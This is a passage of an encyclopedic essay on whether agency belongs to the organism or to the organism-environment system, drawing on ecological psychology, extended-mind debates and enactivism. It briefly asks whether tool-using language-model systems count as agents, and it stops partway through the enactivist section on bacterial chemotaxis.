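# Whether agency belongs to the organism or to organism and environment together, and whether AI systems can be agents

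## What it means to ask where agency lies

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. Walking down a staircase is an action, while tripping and falling down it is not. Few people dispute cases this clear, but philosophers, psychologists and biologists disagree about what makes the difference, and about whether a bacterium or a machine could ever act.

Researchers disagree about what it is that acts. People ordinarily say it is the person or the animal, though nobody can walk downstairs without stairs, and an animal removed from its surroundings could do very little. Some researchers conclude that agency belongs to the animal and its surroundings together, or to a wider collection of bodies, tools and people. Others accept that the animal depends on its surroundings but hold that only the animal acts. The dispute occurs within ecological psychology, which studies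 perception and action as one activity of an animal in its surroundings, and within enactivism, the view that cognition arises from the activity of self-maintaining bodies coupled to their world. Archaeologists and anthropologists who study how people live with things have also joined it.

The dispute is about agency in a narrower sense than the one in which acid acts on metal. Agency in that looser sense is virtually everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, since any two things in a causal relation act on each other.

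### The standard account of action

Most philosophers of action start from intention, following Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who argued in the 1950s and 1960s that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose someone turns on a light, which alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting him is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

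Davidson added a theory of what makes an event intentional, and Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, describes its descendants as the dominant account in philosophy. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's own point of view. For example, a woman wants a book, believes it is upstairs and intends to fetch it, and these states cause her legs to carry her up.

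The words "in the right way" are needed because a fitting mental state can cause exactly the movement a person intended without the person having acted. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His intention caused the slip, but the slip was something that happened to him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. A minority draw the more radical conclusion that agency is a power to start something, which no account of desires and beliefs can capture, and which an agent may use spontaneously, for no reason.

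Simple animals raise a different difficulty. The theory usually takes desires and beliefs to be mental representations, which are inner states with a content, such as *that the book is upstairs*. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. If he was right, and if agency requires them, then a spider building a web does not act, which is hard to accept. Some theorists find a minimal kind of agency even in bacteria, which keep themselves in existence by regulating their exchanges with their surroundings. Defenders of the standard theory can reasonably reply that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. But they then concede that something other than having an intention distinguishes acting in general from being moved.

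The theory also fits some human behaviour poorly. People drive, improvise jazz and climb familiar stairs without deliberating, and critics doubt that each adjustment of the foot depends on a separate inner representation. The theory's defenders answer that such skills usually serve some longer plan, and that nobody has explained planning for next year without representations. Segundo-Ortin also objects that there is still no convincing account of how a mental state could cause behaviour *in virtue of* its content.

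### Organism and environment

Ecological psychologists look for the missing element outside the head as well as inside it. James J. Gibson (1904–1979) and Eleanor Gibson (1910–2002), the American psychologists who founded the school, began with the organism and its environment as a pair. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) explains that the environment in this sense is the surroundings described in relation to what a particular organism can do, rather than the world as physics describes it. The same pond surface is ground for a water strider but an obstacle for a cat.

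The pond offers each of them an affordance, a possibility for action that the environment holds for an animal with given bodily abilities. Gibson held that animals perceive affordances directly. Direct perception means that the animal detects patterns in light, sound or other energy that correspond by natural law to the surroundings, so it does not need to build an inner representation and draw conclusions from it. In a room full of fog, for example, plenty of light reaches the eye, but the light has no structure, and a person sees nothing of the room. Once the fog clears, walls and furniture reflect the light differently, and the pattern is enough for the person to see where they can walk.

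Because affordances and the light that reveals them relate to both organism and environment, ecological psychologists take the organism–environment system as their unit of study. They disagree about whether an affordance is a property of the environment, complemented by some ability of the animal, or a property of the whole system. But they agree that affordances do not cause behaviour. A staircase affords climbing, sitting and jumping off all at once, and none of these happens until the animal acts on one of them. Segundo-Ortin gives this as one reason a theory of affordances still needs a theory of agency.

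### Three questions about one flight of stairs

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions that have separate answers. The first is which thing acts, and so is the bearer of agency. The second is what explains a given action. The third is how much a science must include in its smallest unit of study to understand actions of that kind at all. The three can be distinguished even in a simple case, such as a person climbing a flight of stairs to fetch a book.

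The unit of study is the easiest question to settle, because there is an experiment on it. In *Perceiving affordances*, Warren asked short and tall participants whether steps of different heights looked climbable. According to Lobo and colleagues, each group had a critical height, at which people answered "climbable" half the time, and it was higher for the tall group. When Warren divided each critical height by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared. People in both groups judged a step climbable if its riser, the vertical face, was less than 0.88 times the length of their own leg.

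Warren's model of the body gives the limit as

critical riser height = leg length + upper leg length − lower leg length,

which is the geometry of a leg folded as tightly as it will go. With one foot on the step, the lower leg rises to the knee and the upper leg drops back from the knee to the hip, while the hip stays at the height of the straight leg still on the floor. For someone with a 75 cm leg the ratio of 0.88 puts the limit at 66 cm, and for someone with a 95 cm leg at about 84 cm. Ordinary stairs are nowhere near it: the standard riser in Chinese and Australian public residential buildings is 15 cm, according to *Effects of footwear type and stair riser height on ankle inversion proprioception*.

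So a scientist who measured only stairs, or only legs, would never find the boundary between stairs a person can climb and stairs they can't. Warren concluded that perception for the control of action reflects the dynamics of the animal–environment system, and for this purpose the system does look like the right unit. But the ratio of riser height to leg length describes only what is possible for this body on these stairs, and it is the same whether or not the person climbs them. It can't show who or what does the climbing. The person and stairs may still act together, but that view needs a further premise, as does the view that the person acts alone.

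Explaining why she climbed, on this occasion and in this manner, takes in a different and longer list. She wanted the book. She may have a habit of taking the stairs. How the stairs look to her may matter as well: in *Does perceived steepness deter stair climbing when an alternative is available?*, 229 pedestrians in a shopping mall judged the steepness of stairs they had just encountered, and those who had taken the escalator reported them as steeper, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. (The judgments came after the choice, so the direction of influence is open.)

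The architect belongs on the list too. *Using a stair horizontal-vertical illusion to increase foot clearance* (Skervin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which twelve people climbed a seven-step staircase whose fifth riser was, in some conditions, one centimetre too tall. People tend not to notice such an irregularity, and their feet pass closer to the edge of the step. The paper proposes adding a visual illusion that makes the riser look taller than it is, so that people lift their feet higher. How high a foot rises can thus depend on a builder's error unknown to the climber, or on a pattern a designer added for her safety. The architect is still not the one who climbs the stairs, and drawing the plans was a separate action.

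Some theorists have looked for a mental state that could play the role of the agent. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do, and that the agent is simply the human being who acts. If a desire can explain an action without being the agent, then a feature of the environment, such as a staircase, can too.

### When a tool becomes a part

A well-known argument for moving the boundary of the agent itself comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so that turning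 it on the screen replaces mental rotation. Clark and Chalmers drew a general principle from such cases. If a part of the world functions as a process that we would count as cognitive if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she consulted her memory, because the stored address guides both of them in the same way. The argument applies to the notebook only because Otto rarely acts without it where it is relevant, can easily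 consult it, and trusts what he finds. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. They then extend the argument from Otto's beliefs to Otto himself, whom they regard as a coupling of organism and notebook, and say it is better to "see agents themselves as spread into the world".

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that the argument for extended cognition slides from coupling to constitution. It shows that one thing interacts closely with another and concludes that it is part of the other. They open with a joke that makes the same mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Neurons make a muscle contract by releasing chemicals where they meet it, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is cognitive depends on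 what kind of process goes on in it, and they propose that cognition involves states with underived content. Brain states have such content because their meaning, unlike that of ink in a notebook, does not depend on a convention for reading them. They leave open that cognition could extend beyond the body; *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa 2001) claims only that nobody has shown an actual case.

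In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a part of a cognitive system is itself "cognitive". He asks what it would mean for a single neuron, any more than a pencil, to be cognitive. Aizawa quotes the passage in a 2010 blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*.

This answers the joke, since Clark's view never required the pencil itself to think. It does not settle which couplings make something part of a cognitive system. Clark and Chalmers set conditions on Otto's notebook that require much more than contact, but whether the notebook plays the same role as memory depends on how finely that role is described. On a coarse description, both store an address and supply it on demand. A finer description includes the psychological laws of learning and recall that human memory follows, and there is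 little reason to expect a notebook to follow them. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from sameness of role therefore either count far too much as cognitive or reach an impasse over the right grain of description.

The objection also applies to agency. Stairs do not become part of the climber because climbing depends on them, and a staircase in an unfamiliar building would not meet the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. Even if Clark and Chalmers were entirely right, the result would be a larger Otto, a single agent that includes the notebook, and the notebook would not itself become an agent or a partner in his agency. Adams and Aizawa also require anyone who explains a part by its connection to an agent to know already what makes something an agent, and this requirement applies to every side, including theirs.

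### The candidate answers

One answer is that agency belongs to the organism. Its surroundings make its actions possible and shape them in detail, but nothing in those surroundings acts except other organisms. A rival answer is that agency belongs to the relation between organism and environment, which act together and cannot act alone. The broadest answer is that agency is shared across a network of bodies, materials, tools and other people. On this view, a potter and the clay on the wheel jointly produce the shape of a pot.

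Software companies now call a language model an "agent" when it runs in a loop with tools and pursues a task over many steps. The model can do nothing in the world without the programs that carry out its outputs and the people who start it. Whether the model acts, the whole arrangement acts, or only the people act is the same question as the one about the climber and the stairs, except that here the organism is not the obvious answer.

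## 1896 to 1999: ecological psychology makes the animal an agent

Many psychologists of the late nineteenth century modelled behaviour on the reflex arc, in which a stimulus to a sense organ sends a signal through the nervous system and a muscle responds. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the leg kicks, but nobody would call the kick the patient's action. If all behaviour worked like this, psychologists could explain it without agents, since every movement would begin with a stimulus.

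Ecological psychologists rejected the model and treated the animal as something that acts. They disagreed about what this involved, and by the end of the 1990s some were describing goal-directed behaviour as a property of animal and environment together.

### Dewey's child and candle

In 1896 the American philosopher John Dewey criticised the reflex model in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology*, using an example familiar to his readers. A child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns her fingers and pulls her hand back. On the usual reading, these are two reflexes in a row. The light sets off the reaching, and the burn sets off the withdrawal.

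Dewey objected that the episode begins with an act of looking. The child's eyes, head and body are already moving, and their movements determine what she sees. When she reaches, sight guides her hand, so she has to keep looking at the candle. The burn then completes this activity instead of starting a new one. Dewey thought the child could learn from the burn because the pain belongs to the same activity as the seeing, so that she afterwards sees the light as something that hurts to touch. He concluded that behaviour forms a circuit in which movement and stimulus determine each other.

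He made the same case about a sudden noise that makes someone run away. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had divided this response into the sound, the attention it attracts and the running. But Baldwin had left out what the person was doing beforehand, and a noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone in the dark. Hearing also takes muscular work, such as turning the head. The person runs to get away from the sound, so what they hear continues to control how they run.

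Dewey still allowed psychologists to speak of stimulus and response, provided they meant the parts that events play in reaching some end. When someone walks across a room out of habit, the floor "stimulates" each step only in the sense that the steps follow one another in good order. But a child may have reached for bright lights before and sometimes found a toy, sometimes food and sometimes a flame. When she sees another light, she doesn't know what to do because she doesn't know what kind of light it is, so she has to work out both together.

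On this view, the stimulus no longer starts behaviour, but Dewey did not replace it with an inner cause. He complained that the reflex arc reduced behaviour to a series of jerks, so psychologists had to look for their origin in the pressure of the environment or in some inexplicable variation within the soul or organism. He argued that if behaviour is continuous, psychologists need neither explanation.

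This is incomplete as a theory of agency. Dewey's circuit runs through the child's eye, arm and hand, and the candle plays little part in it, so the paper supports the unity of an organism's activity better than the unity of organism and environment. His account of ends is also too broad. He said it applied equally to a plant producing seed, the circulation of the blood and a self-binding reaper, a farm machine that cuts grain and ties it into bundles. Anyone who doubts that a reaper is an agent needs to add another condition.

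### Gibson's case against the stimulus

James Gibson never named Dewey as an influence, according to Lobo and colleagues, though Eleanor Gibson presented Dewey as a forerunner. James Gibson learned his behaviourism at Princeton from Edwin Holt, who, unusually for a behaviourist, included goals and plans in his explanations. Gibson later rejected the behaviourists' notion of a stimulus because they measured it in physical units unrelated to what the animal could do and assumed that the animal received it passively.

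In his 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, Gibson proposed that a sense includes the movements by which an animal uses it. The visual system includes eyes that turn and focus, a head that turns, and a body that can walk around an obstacle to see what is behind it. Sometimes these movements produce the pattern the animal needs. Segundo-Ortin explains that when an animal moves sideways, near objects shift across its view faster than distant ones. The animal can judge depth from this difference in speed, which it would not have if it kept perfectly still.

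Gibson used the word "invariant" for a pattern in the light that stays constant while other things in the light change. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he wrote that experimenters could not apply an invariant to an observer, as one applies heat to the skin, because it "is not a stimulus". They could only make it available, and the observer might or might not pick it up.

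He was equally concerned to deny that affordances cause animals' behaviour. An earlier version of the idea of affordances appears in the work of the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people see the meaning of a thing as immediately as its colour. Kurt Lewin described objects as having valences, which he drew as arrows pushing the observer towards the object or away from it. Kurt Koffka wrote that a postbox invites people to post letters, but only when they have a letter to post. Both thought that an object's attraction came from the observer's need and belonged to the object as experienced, rather than to the physical object.

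Gibson replied that there is only one postbox. It affords letter-posting to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal service, whether or not that person has a letter to post today. Her needs affect whether she notices the affordance, and she may feel a temporary attraction to the box, but neither changes the affordance. (Some of Gibson's successors later gave this attraction a much larger role.) Since the affordance is the same on days when she posts a letter and days when she walks past, it can't by itself explain why she does one or the other. Gibson's theory thus leaves room for an agent, though he had not yet said much about one.

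He measured the environment relative to the animal's body. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A seat must also be about knee-high, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube.

Animals can also get affordances wrong. In the visual cliff experiments, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sheet of strong glass over a drop and tested whether infants would crawl onto it. Many refused, even after patting the glass. Adults sometimes make the opposite mistake and walk into a closed glass door. James Gibson thought that such a person was controlling his walking properly, given the light that reached him, but had missed the information for a collision, or the light contained too little of it. The door afforded collision even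 though he didn't perceive it. By the ordinary distinction between what people do and what happens to them, he walked towards the door, but the collision happened to him, so what follows from an affordance is not always an action.

Gibson came closest to defining an agent when he described how people and other animals differ from other things in the environment. They move spontaneously, "initiating their own movements", and when something touches them they may touch back. He added that their bodies obey the laws of mechanics without being governed by them, and that infants learn almost at once to tell them from plants and lifeless things. Gibson was describing how animals *look* to other animals, and a mechanical toy that moved in the right way might look the same for a while. He clearly assumed that animals start their own movements, but he did not explain what it takes to start one.

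### Seeing oneself and the room

Gibson also contributed to a theory of agency by claiming that perceiving the world always includes perceiving oneself. The structured light that reaches a point of observation, which he called the ambient optic array, depends on the layout of the surroundings and on where the observer is and how she moves. A person looking across a room sees her own nose and perhaps her hands at the edge of her view. If she looks over open ground, the horizon is at her eye level, so anything that rises above it is taller than that.

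In the chapter before *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson distinguished three kinds of movement by their effects on what the observer sees. Turning the head sweeps the field of view across the optic array, moving a hand brings a familiar shape into view, and walking makes the whole array flow. He called this perception of one's own movement by sight visual kinesthesis.

David Lee, who had studied with the Gibsons, tested the idea with a room whose walls and ceiling could move while the floor stayed still. When the walls swung slightly towards a person standing inside, they created the kind of optical flow that she would normally produce by tipping forward, and she swayed as if correcting her own movement. The experiment supports Gibson's claim that people use vision to perceive their own movement and posture.

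Gibson did not think the optic array alone could specify who is acting. Locomotion makes the array flow in the same way whether it is active or passive, so the driver of a bus and a passenger in the front seat see nearly the same thing. Gibson noted that a person's joints and skin give her further information about how her limbs are moving, which distinguishes walking from being wheeled along. The driver, unlike the passenger, can also change the flow by braking or steering, though no snapshot of the light would show this difference.

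### Time to contact

The clearest example of information that relates an observer to her surroundings is time to contact, the time remaining before she reaches something. In an unpublished manuscript, *Outline of Present Evidence for a Stimulus-Information Theory* (1963), Gibson required researchers making claims of this kind to show both that the information was present in the flowing light and that an observer could register it. The first requirement is geometric, and Lee worked out the geometry of time to contact in what became known as tau theory.

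Suppose an object of width S is at distance D, straight ahead. For small angles, measured in radians, the visual angle θ that it fills is approximately

θ = S / D.

If the distance shrinks at a steady speed v, the angle grows at a rate of approximately

rate of growth = S × v / D².

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

θ / rate of growth = D / v,

which is the time to contact. The width S has cancelled out, and the observer needs to know neither the distance nor the speed.

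A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second towards the back of a parked van 2 metres wide would have the following values:

| Distance to van | Visual angle (radians) | Rate of growth (radians per second) | Angle divided by rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.100 | 0.025 | 4 s |
| 15 m | 0.133 | 0.044 | 3 s |
| 10 m | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2 s |
| 5 m | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1 s |

The rate of growth rises sixteenfold over three seconds. Gibson called this explosive magnification "looming" and regarded it as an especially simple sign of imminent collision.

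A cardboard box 20 centimetres wide, 2 metres away and approached at half a metre per second, would at first fill the same angle as the van, and the angle would grow at the same rate. The cyclist could not tell the box from the van by the angle and its growth rate alone, but she wouldn't need to, because in both cases she has four seconds before contact.

If the cyclist stops 20 metres from the van, the angle stays at 0.1 radians and its rate of growth is zero. Dividing the angle by zero gives no time to contact, which is correct because she is no longer approaching the van. Movement alone isn't enough, because a round water tower fills the same angle throughout for someone cycling around it at a constant distance. The information exists only while the distance between observer and object is changing. It is therefore a fact about both of them over time, and nobody could find it by examining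 either one alone.

Lee also showed how a person might use the ratio to brake. While the cyclist rides at a steady speed, the ratio falls by one second every second. If she brakes with a deceleration a, it changes at a rate of

−1 + a × D / v².

To stop just at the van, she needs a deceleration of v² / 2D, which at 20 metres is 0.625 metres per second squared. Putting this into the formula gives −½. If the ratio is falling by half a second per second or less, she is braking hard enough. If it is falling any faster, she needs to brake harder. She can control her braking by keeping one optical quantity within bounds, without calculating how far away the van is.

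The method assumes a constant speed, so an accelerating object will arrive earlier than it predicts. For someone directly below a ball dropped from 20 metres, the ratio after one second gives about 1.5 seconds to impact, when the true figure is about 1.0. The geometry also does not show that any given animal uses the ratio, so Gibson's second test remains to be met.

The ratio is also the same if the cyclist is standing still and the van is rolling towards her. The rest of the array would distinguish the two cases, because the ground flows past only when she moves over it. But the ratio alone, which best illustrates how perception depends on animal and environment together, does not show which of them is moving, let alone which is acting.

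### What Warren's ratios leave open

William Warren measured affordances in his stair-climbing experiments of 1984. He found that the critical riser height was 0.88 times leg length. He also measured how much energy people spent climbing steps of different heights. The riser height that took the least energy was also a fixed proportion of leg length, about 0.26, and people asked to choose by eye preferred stairs close to that height.

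The riser that takes the least energy to climb is therefore about 20 cm high for someone with a 75 cm leg and about 25 cm for someone with a 95 cm leg. People's judgments followed both ratios, which is good evidence that they see steps in relation to their own bodies rather than in centimetres.

Neither the critical ratio nor the optimal one establishes whether the climber is an agent. A clockwork toy with legs would have a highest step it could climb and a step it could climb most efficiently, and an engineer could express both as proportions of its leg length.

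### Reed's competing cycles

Edward Reed, a philosopher and psychologist who had worked with Gibson's ideas since the 1970s, thought his colleagues had neglected this gap. In *Encountering the World* (1996) he complained that psychologists still modelled behaviour on machines and so ignored "autonomous agency", perhaps the most fundamental problem in their field. Segundo-Ortin reconstructs in detail the theory of intention that Reed had set out in 1993.

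Reed took agency to be the capacity to use one's attention and action to serve one's current intentions. He thought an intention was a pattern in the action itself, in how an animal organises bouts of looking around and bouts of doing something to get a result. Someone making tea glances at the kettle, fills it, looks for a cup and reaches for it, and on Reed's view the intention to make tea consists in the order of these activities. His view differs from the standard theory, in which an intention is a mental state that comes before an action and causes it.

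Reed borrowed from Darwin to explain where such patterns come from. His basic unit is the perception–action cycle, in which an animal detects the information for one affordance and acts on it, which changes what it can detect next. Most situations offer many affordances, so several cycles are possible at once. Reed proposed that these cycles compete, and that intentions emerge from the competition much as species emerge from variation and natural selection. Suppose a bird on a lawn sees a worm and hears a cat. It could feed or fly off, and for a moment it may hop about doing a little of each. When one way of behaving comes to organise its looking and moving, the bird has formed an intention.

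This theory is attractive because it explains purposive behaviour without putting a small decision-maker inside the animal. But natural selection has a fairly definite mechanism, in that some organisms leave more offspring than others, and Reed never specified an equivalent for cycles. Segundo-Ortin objects that Reed tells us cycles compete, but not under what conditions or what makes one win. Reed did say that the availability or scarcity of affordances puts selection pressure on an individual's behaviour. The theory still has to explain why a particular bird flies at a particular moment, when the worm and the cat are both present.

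Reed's account also risks circularity. He said that a person's intentions select a few of the affordances available to her, but also that intentions result from a selection among cycles that use affordances. If the second selection needs an intention to guide it, the theory hasn't explained where intentions come from. If it doesn't, Reed needed to explain what guides it instead.

Other ecological psychologists objected to the Darwinism itself. Reed treated affordances as resources to which animals adapt over generations. Critics call this adaptationism, the view that the environment sets the problems and organisms passively inherit the solutions. Biologists now put more weight on how organisms alter the pressures acting on them, as beavers do when they build a dam. Michael Turvey has argued that adaptationism preserves the division between organism and environment that Gibson wanted to overcome.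 Lobo and colleagues report that Anthony Chemero similarly objects that if animals must conform to the pressure of affordances, their relation to affordances is no longer reciprocal.

Everyday habits such as nail-biting and smoking also pose a problem for Reed. People do these things on purpose, or at least they are not reflexes, yet nail-biting has no use for survival and smoking is harmful. If cycles win by being adaptive, these should have lost. A defender could reply that competition within one person's life need not favour what helps her to survive, because a cigarette brings relief within minutes and lung disease takes decades. This is plausible, but it means that relief, not survival, decides the competition in this case, and Reed would then have to say what decides it in general.

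Reed also treated other people as a source of selection. They instruct and correct us, and so teach us who may use which affordances, and when. This could explain how someone learns to smoke, or to stop. But as Reed recognised, it cannot be the whole explanation, because many animals act without social norms.

Even a complete theory of how the cycles compete would not make them agents. Withagen and Michaels (2005), in *On ecological conceptualizations of perceptual systems and action systems*, argue that perceptual and action systems are abilities of an animal, supported by its anatomy, rather than parts of its body or devices it assembles for the occasion. It follows that the animal, not its perceptual and action systems, perceives and acts. When a bird flies away, the bird is the agent, whichever of its cycles won the competition. Reed's theory is best read as an attempt to explain how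 an animal comes to act for an end, with the animal as the agent throughout.

### Shaw and Turvey's duals

Robert Shaw and Michael Turvey took the opposite approach and began with the whole system. Shaw joined Turvey at the University of Connecticut in 1975, and with several colleagues they formed what became known as the Connecticut School. *Ecological laws of perceiving and acting* (Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, 1981), which Reed co-authored, replied to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that perception requires inference. The paper held that laws of nature exist at the scale of animals and their environments and relate organisms to affordances.

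Shaw and Turvey used the idea of a dual to express such a relation mathematically. Two kinds of thing are duals if one can exchange their names throughout a theory and every true statement remains true. The standard example comes from projective geometry, in which even parallel lines meet, at a point at infinity. In this geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line. Exchanging "point" and "line" and adjusting the verb gives another true statement, that any two lines meet at exactly one point. Neither points nor lines are more basic, and a proof about one yields a proof about the other.

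In their theory, the dual of an affordance is an effectivity, an animal's capacity to carry out a particular action. A step affords climbing to Ann exactly when Ann can climb it. Warren's result fits this theory. We can read the statement that the riser is less than 0.88 times Ann's leg length as a fact about the step, which is low enough for her, or about her leg, which is long enough for the step. Both readings describe the same inequality, so one can't change the affordance without changing the effectivity.

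Turvey later described affordances and effectivities as dispositions, like the solubility of salt and the capacity of water to dissolve it. Chemero objects that dispositions never fail under the right conditions, whereas an animal may misjudge a jump it is able to make. The comparison may also leave out choice, because salt dissolves whenever the conditions are right, but Ann can choose not to climb a staircase she is able to climb.

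Shaw and Turvey therefore needed a way to distinguish the occasions when she climbs. Through the 1980s and 1990s, they and other colleagues developed an approach called intentional dynamics. In ordinary mechanics, one usually starts with a body's position and the forces on it, and works out where the body will end up. Intentional dynamics adds a goal, which sets where the movement should end, and the task is to find the paths that would lead there within the animal's limits of time and energy.

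As a simple case, imagine that a woman is 100 metres from a bus stop, that the bus leaves in 60 seconds, and that she can run at no more than 4 metres per second. If x is the distance in metres that she has covered after t seconds, she can still catch the bus only while

x ≤ 4t and 100 − x ≤ 4(60 − t).

The first condition excludes places she could not have reached yet, and the second excludes places from which she could no longer arrive in time. After 45 seconds, for example, she must have covered at least 40 metres. Together the conditions mark out a region of space and time containing every path that would succeed. Shaw and his colleagues called such a region an omega cell. Many paths fit inside it, such as running now and then waiting, or standing still for 35 seconds and then sprinting.

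On this approach an intention constrains the system as a whole. The woman perceives how much distance and time remain, and this information corresponds to the control she must exert to close the gap, so perceiving and acting are also duals. By 1999 Shaw and Turvey were looking for quantities that stay constant across animal and environment together while the animal moves towards its goal, as total energy does in a closed mechanical system. If such quantities exist, a scientist who studied only the animal would miss the laws of goal-directed behaviour.

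Intentional dynamics improves on Reed in one respect, by specifying how a goal affects the range of possible movements. It explains less about where the goal comes from. The inequalities describe the woman's situation once she intends to catch the bus, but they would be equally true of someone who had decided to walk home.

The mathematics of duals has a more basic limitation as an answer to who acts. Exchanging points and lines keeps a theorem true because the theorem doesn't depend on any further difference between them. Animals and environments do differ in further ways, and critics within ecological psychology later objected that the formalism can't express that one of the pair is alive. "Ann can climb the stairs" and "The stairs are climbable by Ann" imply each other. But when Ann does climb, the only matching statement about the stairs is that she climbed them. Duality shows that the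 *capacity* to climb involves both sides equally, but it gives no reason to think that the stairs take an equal part in the climbing.

### Mutuality

Other ecological psychologists thought the relation between animal and environment was more fundamentally historical than mathematical. Mutuality is the thesis that the two define and form each other, so that neither exists as such without the other. In *Darwin, Ecological Psychology, and the Principle of Animal-Environment Mutuality*, Costall (2001) traces this thesis to the psychology that followed Darwin, including an 1884 essay in which Dewey wrote that the idea of an organism requires the idea of an environment.

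Costall's main example is Darwin's last book, on earthworms. Darwin spent years recording how the soil that worms bring to the surface slowly buries objects there. Over long periods, the worms transform the ground they live in. The dark upper layer of soil, then called vegetable mould, did not exist before them, and the two developed together. A scientist who treated the soil as an independent variable, a fixed condition to which the worms respond, would have missed how the worms change it.

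Darwin also tested how worms pull leaves into their burrows. He gave them unfamiliar leaves and paper triangles, and found that they usually seized these by a pointed end, which makes them easier to pull into a narrow hole. The worms also varied their method with the shape of the object. Darwin compared them to a man who had to plug a tube with the same materials. Costall takes this as evidence that worms are not the automatons of Cartesian psychology.

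Darwin's history of the soil supports mutuality, because the worms and their environment each made the other what it is. In his experiments with leaves, however, only the worms pull things into burrows. Damp soil may determine whether a worm survives, and paper may be harder to grip than a leaf, but these are conditions the worm acts under. Two things can therefore form each other over thousands of years even though only one of them acts.

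Costall argues that Gibson did not hold to mutuality consistently. Early in his 1979 book, Gibson wrote that *animal* and *environment* "make an inseparable pair" and that each term implies the other. Later in the book, he wrote that the organism depends on its environment for its life, while the environment does not depend on the organism for its existence. Costall attributes the inconsistency to a fear that relational thinking would end in relativism, with every animal shut in a private world. Costall himself holds that affordances are real properties of the environment and also depend on animals. For example, grass would not be food if no animal could eat it.

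Gibson could reply that rocks, air and water existed before any animal but became an environment, with places to sit and things to eat, only in relation to animals. The later passage would then be about the planet and the earlier one about the niche. But Gibson also insisted that there is only one environment, and this defence needs two descriptions of it. He left the connection between them rather unclear. The dispute does not affect who acts, because an environment could depend on animals for its existence without doing anything.

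In 1998 Arthur Still and James Good, who developed mutualism in psychology alongside Costall, proposed three conditions for a consistent theory. Its concepts should describe activities that necessarily involve both organism and environment, instead of describing one and adding the other afterwards. The units into which it divides behaviour should retain the properties of the whole. Its explanations should be diachronic, meaning they follow a process through time instead of relating its parts at a single moment.

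"Climbing stairs" satisfies the condition on concepts because nobody can do it without both legs and stairs, while "contracting the thigh muscle" does not. A single upward step satisfies the condition on units because it still includes a body, a surface and a direction of travel. Dewey's circuit is much like this, and he objected that the reflex arc cut behaviour into pieces that no longer included both the organism and its surroundings. The condition on time rules out any explanation based only on the climber's leg length and the riser height, however closely the two match.

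Still and Good offered visual kinesthesis as a concept that meets their standard. It applies to the whole organism, connects the organism with its surroundings, and exists only within an activity that takes time. The cyclist approaching the van perceives her own movement and the van's nearness in the same flow of light, and each time she adjusts the brakes, she changes the flow that guides her next adjustment.

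Agency is harder to fit to Still and Good's three conditions. If agency is a property the animal has by itself, it breaks the rule that a theory's concepts must involve both animal and environment. A mutualist could keep the rule by always speaking of acting *on* or *with* something, such as climbing stairs or pulling a leaf, and then add that the animal is the one doing it. The three conditions neither forbid nor imply this addition.

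## 1991 to 2025: enactivism ties agency to self-maintaining bodies

In 1991 the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive approach in their book *The Embodied Mind*. Like the ecological psychologists, they held that animals can perceive and act without inner representations. But Gibson had concentrated on what the surroundings offer, while enactivists tried to explain what makes the organism itself able to act.

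Dewey's account of behaviour had covered both children and reaping machines. Enactivists hold that a reaping machine is not an agent because it does not produce or maintain itself, so nothing it does can turn out well or badly for it. Their standard example of a self-maintaining system is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

### How a bacterium finds sugar

Read and Szokolszky (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, describe how the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food by rotating its flagella, thin filaments that stick out all around the cell. The cell can't steer. When the flagella rotate together, they form a bundle and drive it forward in a straight line. When they rotate out of step, the cell tumbles and ends up facing in a random direction.

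A bacterium is too small to compare the sugar concentration at its two ends, because the concentration hardly differs over so short a distance. But it can respond to changes in concentration as it swims. While the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in that direction.

Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second. Its runs last two seconds when the sugar is increasing and one second when it is decreasing, and each tumble is equally likely to point it up or down the gradient. A run up covers 40 micrometres and a run down covers 20, so after one of each the cell is 20 micrometres further up the gradient, even though its turns were random.

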